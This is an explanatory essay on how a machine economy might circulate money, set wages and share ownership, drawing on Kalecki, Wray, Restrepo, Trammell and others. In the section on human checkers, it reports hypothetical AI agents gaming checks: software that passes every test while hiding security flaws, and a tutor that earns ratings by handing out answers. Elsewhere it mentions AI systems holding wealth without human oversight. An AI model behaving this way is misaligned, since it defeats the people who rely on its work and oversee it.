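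The saying that "workers spend what they get and capitalists get what they spend" sums up the equation. It also assumes that owners' spending determines their profits. Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, argues that this is so because owners can decide how much to invest and consume next year, but not how much they will sell or earn.

In *When Robots Make Drones*, the economist L. Randall Wray applies this to an economy without wages, a case he takes from a question by the economist Joan Robinson. All of the owners' spending would come back to them as profit, but Wray doesn't think they would be better off. A small number of owners would consume little, and the firms supplying them would need few new machines. Owners would then look for profit in buying paintings, land and shares from each other, and the economy would swing between boom and bust.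 In Wray's view, workers steady today's economy because they have to spend most of their income on necessities, whatever markets are doing.

In the argument about low profits, Wray assumes that firms invest mainly to serve consumers. In the steel loop, investment is high even though nobody consumes anything, so profit is also high under Kalecki's equation.

The worry about instability is harder to answer. Kalecki considers what happens if firms that have been expanding steadily become more cautious. Suppose 10 percent of machines wear out each year and firms also want 20 percent more machines, so they order new ones equal to 30 percent of the existing stock. If they decide to expand by only 10 percent, orders fall to 20 percent of the stock. Owners' consumption falls in line with profits, and a third of the capacity that was in use now stands idle. Firms with idle machines have less reason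 to expand, so they cut their orders again.

Kalecki saw no reason why growth should then return to its old path. The economy might simply go on replacing worn-out machines.

Firms could solve this problem if they all agreed to reinvest everything, since each could then be sure of finding customers. This was how Tugan-Baranovsky's economy of coal and iron was supposed to work. But *Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020) quotes Kalecki's remark that capitalists "certainly do not invest as a class". A single company that owned every mine and robot factory would not need an agreement, since it would be its own customer. A closed machine economy might therefore be more stable if one company owned it than if thousands of firms competed in it.

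A government could steady the circulation of money. In a fuller version of Kalecki's equation, budget deficits and net exports raise profits, and workers' saving lowers them. Kalecki thought government spending, especially on weapons, had done a lot to keep postwar capitalist economies busy. In his view, it helped even if the government paid for it by taxing capitalists, because they would not cut their own spending by as much. Spending paid for by taxing workers would not help, because they would have to buy less. An economy without wages has no workers to tax, so nearly any government spending would support sales.

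Regular payments to people could also steady spending, as Wray says wages do. People need to buy food every month, even if AI firms have lost confidence in the future. If all the firms in the illustration suddenly stopped buying, people's purchases would keep sales at 20 instead of zero. Wray would rather have the government guarantee everyone a job, with wages and benefits high enough to buy what the robots produce.

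### Why would AI firms want the money?

Government payments help people only if AI firms accept the money. A person with no useful skills and no property seems to be in the same position as cousin_it's lions. But a firm that wants nothing people can make may still need dollars to pay its taxes.

Chartalism is the idea that taxes create a demand for money. *Money and Taxes* (Wray, 1998) traces it to Adam Smith, who thought that paper money might have some value if people had to pay certain taxes with it, even if nobody would exchange it for gold. The German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp later defined a state's money as whatever the state's pay offices accept.

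In the illustration, the AI firms owe 20 in tax every period, and new money comes only from the government. If the government gives all of it to people, the firms can earn it only by selling things to people. The firms could pay the tax without doing so only until their savings ran out. The tax therefore makes the firms need the money that people have. A government could achieve much the same by collecting groceries from the firms and handing them out, but money lets people choose what to buy.

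Wray goes further in *What Are Taxes For?*, arguing that a national government with its own currency does not need tax revenue to spend. The first period of the illustration fits this claim, since the government buys 20 worth of goods before anyone has money to pay taxes. Wray makes exceptions for local governments and for countries that use a foreign currency or fix their own to gold or another currency. Taxes would still limit how much people and firms could spend, which matters a great deal once firms are producing all they can.

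The anonymous blog Social Democracy for the 21st Century's *Useful Pages* (2024) points out that Wray claims taxes are enough to make people accept a currency, not that they are the only possible reason. The blog disputes even this weaker claim, because in a hyperinflation, when prices rise extremely fast, people may refuse the currency even though the government still demands it for taxes. Some Latin American governments have also struggled to get people to use the national currency in contracts.

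These cases show that a tax cannot guarantee what a dollar will buy. If a government pays out far more than it collects and firms have no spare capacity, the firms can earn their tax money by selling very little. But a firm that owes the tax still has to get some dollars, so people's payments would buy something as long as the government enforced the tax and kept its spending under control.

### Private money and barter

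The 80 that circulated without a government could have been bank money, or tokens that one of the AI firms issued, as long as the other firms trusted the issuer. Godley and Lavoie distinguish government money from bank money, which banks create when they make loans and which disappears when borrowers repay them. Repayments drain money as taxes do, so banks would have to keep making new loans. If they stopped lending while firms went on repaying, sales would fall much as they did under the government that taxed without spending.

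According to Takshashila Institution's *The Coming Era of Autonomous Economies* (2026), a system called x402 already lets AI agents buy data and other digital services without a person approving each purchase. But a new payment system does not require a new currency, because agents can use the system to spend ordinary dollars.

The steel company and the robot maker can trade without money because each wants what the other produces. Barter gets much harder with more companies. If a chip maker wants steel but the steel company has no use for chips, the chip maker first has to find something the steel company wants.

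An AI agent could in principle search through far more possible swaps than a person. Rohit and Imas tested whether that would be enough to make barter work in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?* Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. Barter worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half got what they wanted. A central planner improved the results only slightly.

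Rohit and Imas then let the agents write IOUs. The agents said in conversation that using the IOUs as money would be sensible, but never did so. When Rohit and Imas set up an exchange with money and prices, every agent got the good it wanted, and the number of steps grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

The exchange had a large advantage because the experimenters designed it and it ran without friction. More capable agents might also manage barter in larger groups, or turn their IOUs into money. But barter is difficult mostly because the number of possible swaps grows much faster than the number of traders. In an economy with thousands of goods, AI firms would have a strong reason to use some kind of money, though not necessarily a government's.

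Using private money would not free the firms from the government's tax. The government could value their sales in dollars, whatever they were paid in, and demand a fifth of that value in dollars. The firms would then need to earn dollars from the people who had them. But the government would have to be able to see the trades and punish firms that didn't pay. How well it could do this would depend partly on what it chose to tax. If it could do neither, the firms could go on trading in their own tokens, and people would be left with dollars that the firms didn't need.

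## When would AI agents still need to buy from people?

If AI firms had no need for dollars, people could still offer them work. The firms might accept even if AI agents were better at every job, because of the economic principle of comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties gain from trade when each concentrates on what it can produce by giving up less of other goods than the other party would.

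*Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson, 2026) uses the example of two growers. If each spends all their time on one crop, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up 2 carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up 4. Adam should therefore grow carrots and get his bananas from Betty.

Suppose that without trade, Adam and Betty each spend half their time on each crop. With trade, Adam grows only carrots, while Betty spends four-fifths of her time on bananas and the rest on carrots. Adam then swaps 3.6 carrots for 1.2 bananas.

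| | Carrots | Bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Adam without trade | 4 | 1 |
| Adam with trade | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Betty without trade | 5 | 2.5 |
| Betty with trade | 5.6 | 2.8 |

Both end up with more of everything. Hendrickson thinks that people who expect machines to do all the work have overlooked this.

Betty buys carrots from Adam only because her time is limited. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that AI has a similar limit. Compute that is doing bookkeeping can't also design a bridge, just as a highly skilled person working on an assembly line can't teach at a university at the same time. While compute is scarce, a firm can gain by leaving some work to people.

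### A job at 4 cents an hour

Unlike Betty, who can't buy more hours, an AI firm can buy more compute. If 5 cents of compute does an hour of a bookkeeper's work, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than 5 cents an hour. Comparative advantage still holds, because a firm that hires the bookkeeper at 4 cents an hour saves a cent for each hour of work. But if a day's food costs $5, the bookkeeper would have to work 125 hours to buy it.

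*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) includes this ceiling in a formula for production costs. For any work that AI can do as well as people, firms pay the lower of the wage and the cost of AI. The two are equal while firms are switching to AI and still use both.

The most people can charge for their work depends on what AI costs as well as what it can do. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that firms will hand over work when AI is cheaper than a person, not when a demonstration shows that it can do the job. If an hour of bookkeeping took $80 of compute, bookkeepers could charge up to $80, however good the AI was. People lose this protection as compute gets cheaper or AI agents need less of it. A reply to Tabarrok on the Effective Altruism Forum, also under the title *AGI will not make labor worthless*, points out that this can happen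 even if AI isn't free, as long as it is easy to scale up and cheaper than keeping a person alive.

Employment figures might not show the problem. In a simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), all 14 human workers keep their jobs when basic AGI enters the market, but specialists' wages fall by 30 percent and coordinators' by 46 percent. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers to horses. People still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any particular level.

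### Twigs for water

The animals in cousin_it's example face the same ceiling when they offer a factory owner twigs for water. Suppose a bundle of twigs is worth 1 cent to the owner, and the water an animal drinks in a day is worth $2 to the factory. The animals may well have a comparative advantage in gathering twigs, and the owner might be happy to trade. But a bundle would buy only half a percent of a day's water, so the animals could still die of thirst.

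The twigs are as good as they were before the factory came, but water has become more expensive because the factory has a more profitable use for it. An animal that owned the spring could do very well by selling water to the factory, so part of the problem for an animal without a spring is that it has nothing to sell except its work.

### What would 5 cents buy?

Five cents an hour is a starvation wage at today's prices, but very cheap compute would lower prices too. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AGI can do every kind of work, given enough compute, and the amount of compute grows without limit. For each kind of work:

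work done = hours of human work + compute / α

Here α is the compute needed to replace an hour of human work. It can be high for some jobs but is always finite.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, it becomes ever more valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. Supplementary work can stay the same size without holding back growth, and might include hospitality, literature and the work of judges.

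Suppose an economy has 100 people, and each unit of output takes one hour of power-plant work and one hour of repairs, so both are bottlenecks. AI needs 2 units of compute to replace an hour of power-plant work and 8 to replace an hour of repairs. Without AI, half the people do each job and they produce 50 units, or half a unit per person. With plenty of compute, everyone does repairs, where they save the most compute, and AI does everything else.

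| Compute | Output | Wage per hour, in units of output | Labour share | Output if everyone stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| 1,200 | 200 | 0.8 | 40% | 120 |
| 9,200 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 8% | 920 |
| 99,200 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.8% | 9,920 |

The wage is 0.8 because an hour of human repairs saves 8 units of compute, and 10 units of compute can make one unit of output. People earn more than they did without AI, but their wage then stays the same while the economy grows fiftyfold, so their share of income tends to zero. AI firms still buy work from people, but by the last row those firms would lose less than 1 percent of output if everyone quit, which is what Restrepo's title refers to.

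AI has to do some of the repairs, even though people have a comparative advantage in them. 100 people can do only 100 hours of repairs, so relying on them alone would limit output to 100 units forever. Once AI also does repairs, its cost sets the wage. Restrepo compares this to trade between a very large country and a small one, where the large country makes both goods and its costs determine their prices.

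More efficient AI doesn't necessarily lower the wage in this model. If AI needed half as much compute for both jobs, the people doing repairs would save half as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so the wage would still be 0.8. If AI improved only at repairs, and needed 2 units of compute instead of 8, the wage would fall to 0.5, which is what people earned without AI.

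Workers can't earn less on average than they did before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. If firms paid them less than they could make there, the economy would gain by letting them leave. This protects workers as a group but not every worker. Someone whose rare skill commanded a high wage could lose most of that wage as soon as AI learned the skill. Restrepo expects such sudden losses if automation is limited by AI's abilities, and a more gradual adjustment if it is limited by a shortage of compute.

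The ceiling on wages also applies to supplementary work. If AI never took over hotel reception, for instance, it would be because receptionists earned less than the compute needed to replace them would cost. Restrepo thinks that enough compute could replace even the human touch. He thinks few people would insist on a human therapist if a team of AI experts who knew them perfectly were available at any hour.

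### Land for the zone without AI

A zone without AGI needs land. Adam can give up trading with Betty and live on his own carrots only if he keeps his field. If someone else owns it and Adam has to eat 5 of his 8 carrots to stay alive, he can pay at most 3 carrots in rent. A robot that grows 10 carrots on the same field and uses one carrot's worth of electricity can pay 9, so Adam may have nowhere to farm even though he is as skilled as before. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* asks how productive a farmer is without land, a tractor or seeds.

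Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* adds land to a standard production formula:

output = A × labour^a × capital^b × land^c

A is the level of technology, and the three exponents add up to 1. Suppose c is 0.1 and AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000, while land stays the same. Wages then fall by half unless A doubles.

Epoch AI thinks AI-driven innovation could keep wages stable or rising for many years, but not forever, because productivity can't keep growing indefinitely. Growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, more and more AI systems would bid up the price of land and energy. In the past, wages could not stay below what people needed to live, because workers would starve and the resulting shortage would push wages back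 up. If AI can replace workers, wages could fall as low as the cost of running the AI. Epoch AI puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Restrepo accepts that the argument for stable wages fails if land or energy is scarce, but expects AI to help expand the supply of both. He also says the total of wages and land rents would still rise. That would help people who own land, but a person with no property would need AI to lower food prices faster than competition for land raised them.

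### Spending money that never comes back

In the models so far, people buy goods with whatever they earn from their work. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider a different problem, that the money people spend at AI firms may never return to them.

Their model has two traders, A and B, and each can be a person, an AI agent or a whole group. In every period, A spends a share p of its money on B's products and the rest on its own. B spends a share q on A's products and the rest on its own. So:

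A's money next period = (1 − p) × A's money + q × B's money

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The total amount of money is fixed, and in the long run A holds q / (p + q) of it. The more A buys from B, the less money A has.

Suppose A gets a units of enjoyment from each dollar spent on its own products and b from each dollar spent on B's. If the total amount of money is 1, A's long-run enjoyment per period is:

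V(A) = q × [p × b + (1 − p) × a] / (p + q)

For example, suppose A and B have $100 between them, A gets 10 units of enjoyment per dollar from its own products (a = 10), and B spends all its money at A. If A buys only from itself, it ends up with the whole $100 and gets 1,000 units a period. If A spends all its money at B, the two keep exchanging their money, and A has $50 on average. To get 1,000 units from $50, A needs 20 units per dollar from B's products, twice what it gets from its own.

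The factor of two comes from the time money takes to return. A can spend the same dollar on itself every period, but a dollar it spends at B takes an extra period to come back, so A can use it only half as often. If B spent only half its money at A, dollars would take longer to come back, and B's products would have to be three times as good. In general, if B spends a share q of its money at A, A buys from B only if b / a is at least 1 + 1/q.

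B faces the same calculation, where c is the enjoyment it gets from a dollar spent on A's products and d is the enjoyment it gets from a dollar spent on its own. Cai and colleagues look for equilibria, meaning spending patterns in which neither trader can do better by changing only its own spending. The last column below shows the results if both traders start with $50 and get 10 units of enjoyment per dollar from their own products and 30 from each other's.

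| Equilibrium | When it exists | Enjoyment for each trader |
|---|---|---|
| Neither buys from the other | Always | 500 |
| Each spends part of its money at the other | b is more than 2a and c is more than 2d | 1,000 |
| Each spends everything at the other | b is at least 2a and c is at least 2d | 1,500 |
| One spends everything at the other, which spends only part in return | The trader that spends part gets exactly double, and the other gets more than double | Not possible with these numbers |

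In the second equilibrium, A spends a share d / (c − d) at B, and B spends a share a / (b − a) at A. Both shares are half here. Trade can fail even when it would help both. If each got 15 units per dollar from the other, full trade would give each 750 units instead of 500. But either could get 1,000 by keeping its money while the other went on buying, so full trade is not an equilibrium.

With more traders, a seller's own spending can matter more than how much it sells per dollar. In one example, a trader can get 9.8 units per dollar from one seller and only 1 from another. The first seller spends 1 percent of its money on the trader's products, while the second spends half. The trader does slightly better buying from the second, because it then holds 27 percent of all the money, compared with less than 3 percent if it buys from the first.

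The title refers to a case with two people and two superintelligent AI agents, where the agents give every buyer more per dollar than a person can. The agents never buy from people, because they do better buying from themselves or each other. Money spent on AI therefore never returns to people, and people who kept buying would eventually run out. In equilibrium, people trade only with people and gain nothing from superintelligence, however good its products are.

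### Where does the doubling come from?

The result assumes that agents are extremely patient. Cai and colleagues count only long-run enjoyment and leave discounting for future work. Suppose B spends everything at A, and A values each period's enjoyment half as much as the previous period's. A dollar that A keeps using at home is then worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 in total. A dollar that goes to B and back is worth b + b/4 + b/16 and so on, or about 1.33 × b. A therefore buys from B if b is at least 15, which is 50 percent more than the 10 it gets at home. If A cared only about the present, it would buy from B whenever b was above 10.

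Prices also never change in the model. If B offered 15 units per dollar, it could cut its price by a quarter and give A the 20 it needs. People who were losing all their money to AI firms would also cut their prices, perhaps until the firms found something worth buying. Trade could then continue, though the price might be as low as that of the twigs.

A more important assumption is that traders can produce for themselves at no cost. A trader that buys from itself gets the product and keeps the dollar, and never runs short of time, electricity or materials. Betty bought carrots because growing them herself would have meant growing fewer bananas. The superintelligent agents face no such trade-off, so if they are better at everything, they don't need to buy from people. This is why Cai and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Hendrickson.

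Traders also don't change their spending shares as they run out of money, which is why A can gain so much by keeping B's dollars. Nobody adds money or moves it back, as a government would if it taxed AI firms and paid people.

The model is still a useful warning that people can't keep buying from AI firms unless money comes back to them. The doubling condition is easy to meet for anything that AI agents can't make themselves, because a is then zero and any benefit is at least twice as large. The best candidates are work that AI agents can't check for themselves and goods that buyers want because a person made them.

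### People as checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people will still be needed. In their model, AI agents can do more and more work, but people have to check whether the result is what they wanted, so human checking is the scarce input.

Two costs determine what happens to a task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (compute × knowledge)

cost to check = expert's wage × time until mistakes show up / expert's experience

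Doubling compute halves the cost of automating work but doesn't change the cost of checking it. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 10. If mistakes show up within an hour, checking costs $10, and if they take 1,000 hours, it costs $10,000. Catalini and colleagues count the waiting time as a cost because someone remains responsible for the work in the meantime.

A firm automates a task if AI costs less than a worker, and has people check the result if checking fits its budget. This gives four groups of tasks:

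| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a worker | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| A worker is cheaper than AI | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The danger is in the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm saves money by using AI agents without checking them. An agent there might write software that passes every test but has a hidden security flaw. An AI tutor might get excellent ratings by giving students the answers. Catalini and colleagues measure such work with this formula:

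unchecked, misaligned work = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

L is the total amount of AI work, s is the share that people can check, and τ is how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people want, from 0 to 1. Suppose AI agents do 1,000 units of work, people can check 60 percent of it, and τ is 0.9. The misaligned work is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 units. If AI work grows tenfold while the checked share falls to 30 percent and τ to 0.8, the misaligned work rises to 1,400 units, 35 times as much.

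The model subtracts this work from what people can consume or invest. If output tripled from 500 to 1,500 in the example, the amount left over would fall from 460 to 100. Catalini and colleagues call this extreme a Hollow Economy, in which GDP booms but AI agents use up resources meant for people while producing things that only look useful, and people discover the hidden damage later.

Catalini and colleagues expect checking to get harder over time. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and AI is taking that work from beginners. They cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Every correction the remaining experts make can also become training data for the AI that replaces them. The paper suggests simulated practice for beginners, better tools for inspecting what AI agents do, and laws that make firms pay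 for the harm their agents cause.

### Could machines do the checking?

The model's equations partly assume that people are necessary. Unchecked AI work adds nothing to production, even when it is right, and output is zero if people spend no time on steering and checking. Restrepo instead assumes that enough compute can replace any human work, which would include checking. The disagreement is mostly about what AI will be able to do, which neither model can settle.

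Another assumption in the model is that a unit of misaligned work cancels out a whole unit of output. A bad translation might waste only a little electricity, while a hidden flaw in a power grid could destroy far more than it cost to make.

AI agents would no longer need human checkers if machines could check reliably. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work, so errors slip through while everyone feels safer. Their model therefore includes a large penalty for AI checking AI, which would be smaller if the two systems made different kinds of mistakes. Some checks don't need judgment, and the model already treats running a software test as ordinary work that AI can take over.

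Firms might also stop paying for checks that are still needed. If someone else bears the cost of a failure, a firm can make more money by skipping the check. So the people who do these checks could lose their jobs because the law is weak, even if AI has not become any better at checking.

Finally, checking matters in this model because the work is supposed to serve people. The steel company can weigh the steel it produces, and the robot maker can see whether a robot digs, so neither needs a person to confirm that a customer is happy. Catalini and colleagues allow for this with a parameter that sets the value of what AI agents consume. This consumption is pure waste if the parameter is zero, but if it is one, the agents are humanity's legitimate successors and the apparent leak is their income.

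Even if checking remained necessary, it might not employ many people. Catalini and colleagues expect the value of checking to go to a shrinking group of top experts as AI agents improve, which would leave everyone else needing another source of income.

### Goods that need a person

Some goods, such as concerts and football matches, are worth more to buyers because people provide them. The economist Philip Trammell calls these human-intrinsic goods in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A robot could play the same notes as a musician, but the performance would be worth less to an audience that values hearing a person.

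Even a mild taste for such goods could in theory keep the labour share high. Trammell gives an example in which a person's enjoyment is:

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. However many people consume, machine-made goods can give them up to 10 units of enjoyment, and human-made goods only 1. But machines can keep producing more, while the amount of human work per person is fixed. If L is 1, and prices reflect how much people enjoy a little more of each good, spending changes as follows:

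| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human-made goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

If robots make almost everything nearly free and people tire enough of additional machine-made goods, they spend almost all their money on concerts and the like, and labour's share of income approaches 100 percent.

Businesses already see some demand for human service. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes how Starbucks tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per cafe. Starbucks's chief executive said that small details and hospitality got customers to stay. This example may not carry over to an economy that doesn't need people, because today's baristas also make the coffee and their customers have incomes.

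Trammell doubts that this demand will keep the labour share high. One reason is the time that buyers must spend. A concert takes an evening, and people give up more by attending as other entertainment gets better. Many people already prefer Waymo's driverless taxis to taxis with human drivers, and Trammell thinks the rich ones among them would not choose a human driver even if the ride were free.

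Machines could also invent new goods faster than people tire of old ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers, but inventors later came up with cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink likewise fell from more than 50 percent of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20 percent today. Nobody else could sell the same drink, but companies kept creating other sodas that people liked.

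Human performances would also compete for spending with other scarce things, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts. Countries might spend ever more on weapons, because each wants to have more than its rivals. A rich person who wants to impress others can buy a rocket company instead of hiring a large staff. Trammell concludes that human-intrinsic goods will probably slow the fall in the labour share but not reverse it. These goods may do better in sport, since people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, even though computers are stronger.

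### Who would pay the singers?

An AI firm may need to buy electricity, but it has no obvious reason to buy human-intrinsic goods, such as a person's singing. Demand for these goods therefore depends on people having money to spend.

Singers can't live by singing for each other, because none of them produces food. Their money has to come first from someone who owns part of the machine economy or receives money from the government. If an owner of robot farms pays singers $100 and they spend it on the farms' food, the money returns to the owner and can pay for another concert. This can continue for as long as the owner wants more concerts.

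The number of owners makes a large difference to the demand for human performers. In Trammell's formula, the first unit of human performance adds 0.63 units of enjoyment for a listener, but the tenth adds less than 0.0001. Ten singers who depended on a single owner would be competing for very little. With ten owners, each owner could hire one singer and get the full 0.63 units.

Trammell calculates that, with five machine-made goods for every human-made one, anyone with less than about 38 percent of the average budget would buy only machine-made goods. Richer people would spend a larger part of their budget on human work, up to about five-sixths. Human-intrinsic goods could therefore support the most workers if many people already had a good income from another source, such as shares in the machine economy or government payments.

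## Could people live off a machine economy by owning it or taxing it?

People without wages could still get an income from the machine economy by owning part of it or by having a government tax it. Either way, taking income out slows the economy's growth, as in the steel loop, because the economy grows by reinvestment. Owners and governments therefore both have to decide how much to take now, since taking more leaves less to take from later.

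### How fast would people's share shrink?

Sharma's *Growth Without Us*, the paper built on von Neumann's growth model, has a formula for the human ownership share, the fraction of the machine economy's wealth that belongs to people. Suppose wealth earns a return of r a year, total wealth grows at g, and people consume a fraction c of their wealth each year. They reinvest the rest of their return, so their wealth grows at r − c. Their share is their wealth divided by total wealth, so:

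growth of people's share = (r − c) − g

The share therefore shrinks at the rate g − r + c. In von Neumann's model the return equals the growth rate, so the share shrinks at the rate c. If people consume 3 percent of their wealth a year, their share halves in about 23 years and falls to about a twentieth of its original size after a century. Faster growth makes people richer but doesn't slow the decline in their share.

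The formula allows three end states, depending on how much people consume:

| People consume each year | Their share of wealth | Their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| No more than r − g | Stays the same or grows | Grows at least as fast as the economy |
| More than r − g but less than r | Shrinks towards zero | Keeps growing |
| More than r | Shrinks towards zero | Shrinks towards zero |

If r equals g, the first row means that people can keep their share only by consuming nothing.

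However, people's share can shrink only if someone else owns the rest and consumes less. If people owned everything, their consumption would slow the whole economy's growth to r − c, and they would still own all of it. So r = g is a good approximation only once people own a small part of the total.

The other owners could be AI systems that hold property in practice, even if the law doesn't recognise them as owners. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) gives the example of a newsletter that an AI system writes, sells and delivers. Automated payments and smart contracts (agreements that a program carries out) could keep the system running indefinitely with no human oversight, and its human owner might be impossible to trace.

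Suppose people start with 90 percent of all wealth and AI systems with 10 percent. All wealth earns 5 percent a year. People consume 3 percent of their wealth each year, while the AI systems reinvest everything they earn.

| Year | People's wealth | AI systems' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 245 | 122 | 67% |
| 100 | 665 | 1,484 | 31% |
| 200 | 4,914 | 220,265 | 2% |

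People's share falls slowly at first and takes 73 years to reach one half. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people would not remain a class of wealthy owners by default, even if they owned everything when AI took over the work. The table supports that claim only if some wealth first leaves human ownership.

### When does the share matter more than the amount?

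By year 200, people own only 2 percent of the economy but are 55 times as rich as at the start. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which a human economy continues beside a booming AI economy. The human share of the total gradually shrinks toward zero, although inequality among people may fall.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that with astronomical growth, even a tiny share of income would be a fortune. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) objects that this fails if growth happens mostly in the virtual world while food stays scarce. Food prices would then rise as other uses competed for the same resources, as biofuels have done in recent famines, and a tiny share of income would buy very little food.

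For example, suppose land is always worth a fifth of all wealth. In year 0 of the table, land is worth 20, and people could buy all of it several times over if they sold everything they had. In year 200, it is worth about 45,000, and they could buy only 11 percent of it. Their wealth then buys 55 times as much software or robots as in year 0, because those prices don't rise with total wealth, but it buys less land.

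So what people own matters, as well as how much. People who kept their land and lived on the rent would gain as the AI systems bid for it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models this problem with an economy in which cheap machine-made goods leave people with more money to spend on things in fixed supply, and access to those things depends on who owns them.

The size of the share also affects how much power people have. Someone with 2 percent of the votes at a shareholders' meeting has little say over what a company does, however much the shares are worth.

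### Which people?

Humans as a group could keep a large share of the machine economy while most individuals owned nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that people in general would lose their economic power when wages end, because some would still earn significant income from capital. It adds that these people would be a small fraction of humanity.

The same arithmetic applies between families. Suppose a rich family earns 5 percent a year on its wealth and consumes 1 percent of that wealth, while a poorer family earns 4 percent and consumes 3 percent. The rich family's wealth grows at 4 percent a year and the poorer family's at 1 percent, so the ratio of their wealth doubles about every 23 years.

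Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to leave almost everything to the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated investors. Richer people tend to save more, and they can earn higher returns because they can afford better managers and have access to more kinds of investment. Trammell and Patel cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a milder case, in which everyone's capital earns the same return. Inequality would then stay at its existing level while everyone got much richer. But this also requires rich and poor to consume the same fraction of their wealth, which is hard for a family with very little.

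Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, at rates that rise with wealth. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an economist's reply, quotes them as calling it "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". According to the reply, their argument combines several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax.

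### Taxing what people buy

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes two stages. In the first, AI replaces workers, but people still consume most of what the economy can spare. In the second, AI systems also use most of the output for purposes other than human consumption.

Taxes on wages fail early in this process. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output:

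maximum revenue = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how much less people work when the tax takes more of their pay. If ε is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, but less than 5 percent when the labour share is 5 percent.

Many governments would collect a smaller share of income well before that, because they tax wages more heavily than profits. If a government takes 40 percent of wages and 20 percent of profits, and wages fall from 60 to 55 percent of income, its revenue falls from 32 to 31 percent of income. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect for the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12 percent, and governments expand services such as health care and education as much as people want. Deficits then grow by nearly 1 percent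 of output, almost entirely because income shifts from wages to more lightly taxed capital. If governments kept these services at today's level, deficits would shrink by 1.5 percent of output. Public services could grow by 7.3 percent without increasing deficits, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption in the first stage. A 25 percent sales tax raises the price of $100 of goods to $125, so the government gets a fifth of what people spend, whether the money came from wages, dividends or savings. Owners who reinvest their profit pay nothing until they spend it on consumption, so the tax doesn't discourage them from building machines. The rate would have to be about 37.5 percent to replace all existing US taxes.

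In a model without workers, a government could make everyone's consumption almost equal by taxing consumption at an extremely high rate and sharing out the revenue. The tax would not reduce investment, because it takes the same fraction of spending every year. Real governments would have to set a much lower rate, since very high rates would encourage black markets and evasion.

The same principle applies to new taxes on AI, such as a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. A token tax could apply when a family uses an AI tutor. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt a factory that uses the same AI to plan production, because the tax would raise the cost of making all its products.

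### Harvesting the machines

A tax on human consumption raises little if a few owners have everything they want and reinvest nearly all their profit, and it raises nothing in a closed machine economy. For this second stage, Korinek and Lockwood model a single AI system that owns all the capital. The system spends part of its output on its own goals, and the government cannot tax that part. The government takes a fixed fraction of everything else, gives it to people, and leaves the rest to grow.

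Suppose the capital starts at 100 and, after the AI system's spending on itself, would grow by 10 percent a year without a tax. With a 2 percent tax, the government collects 2 percent of 110, or 2.2, at the end of the first year and leaves 107.8 for the next.

| Tax rate | Revenue in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2 | 4.3 | 13.3 | 87.2 |
| 4% | 4.4 | 7.2 | 16.3 | 63.5 |
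| 8% | 8.8 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 15.8 |

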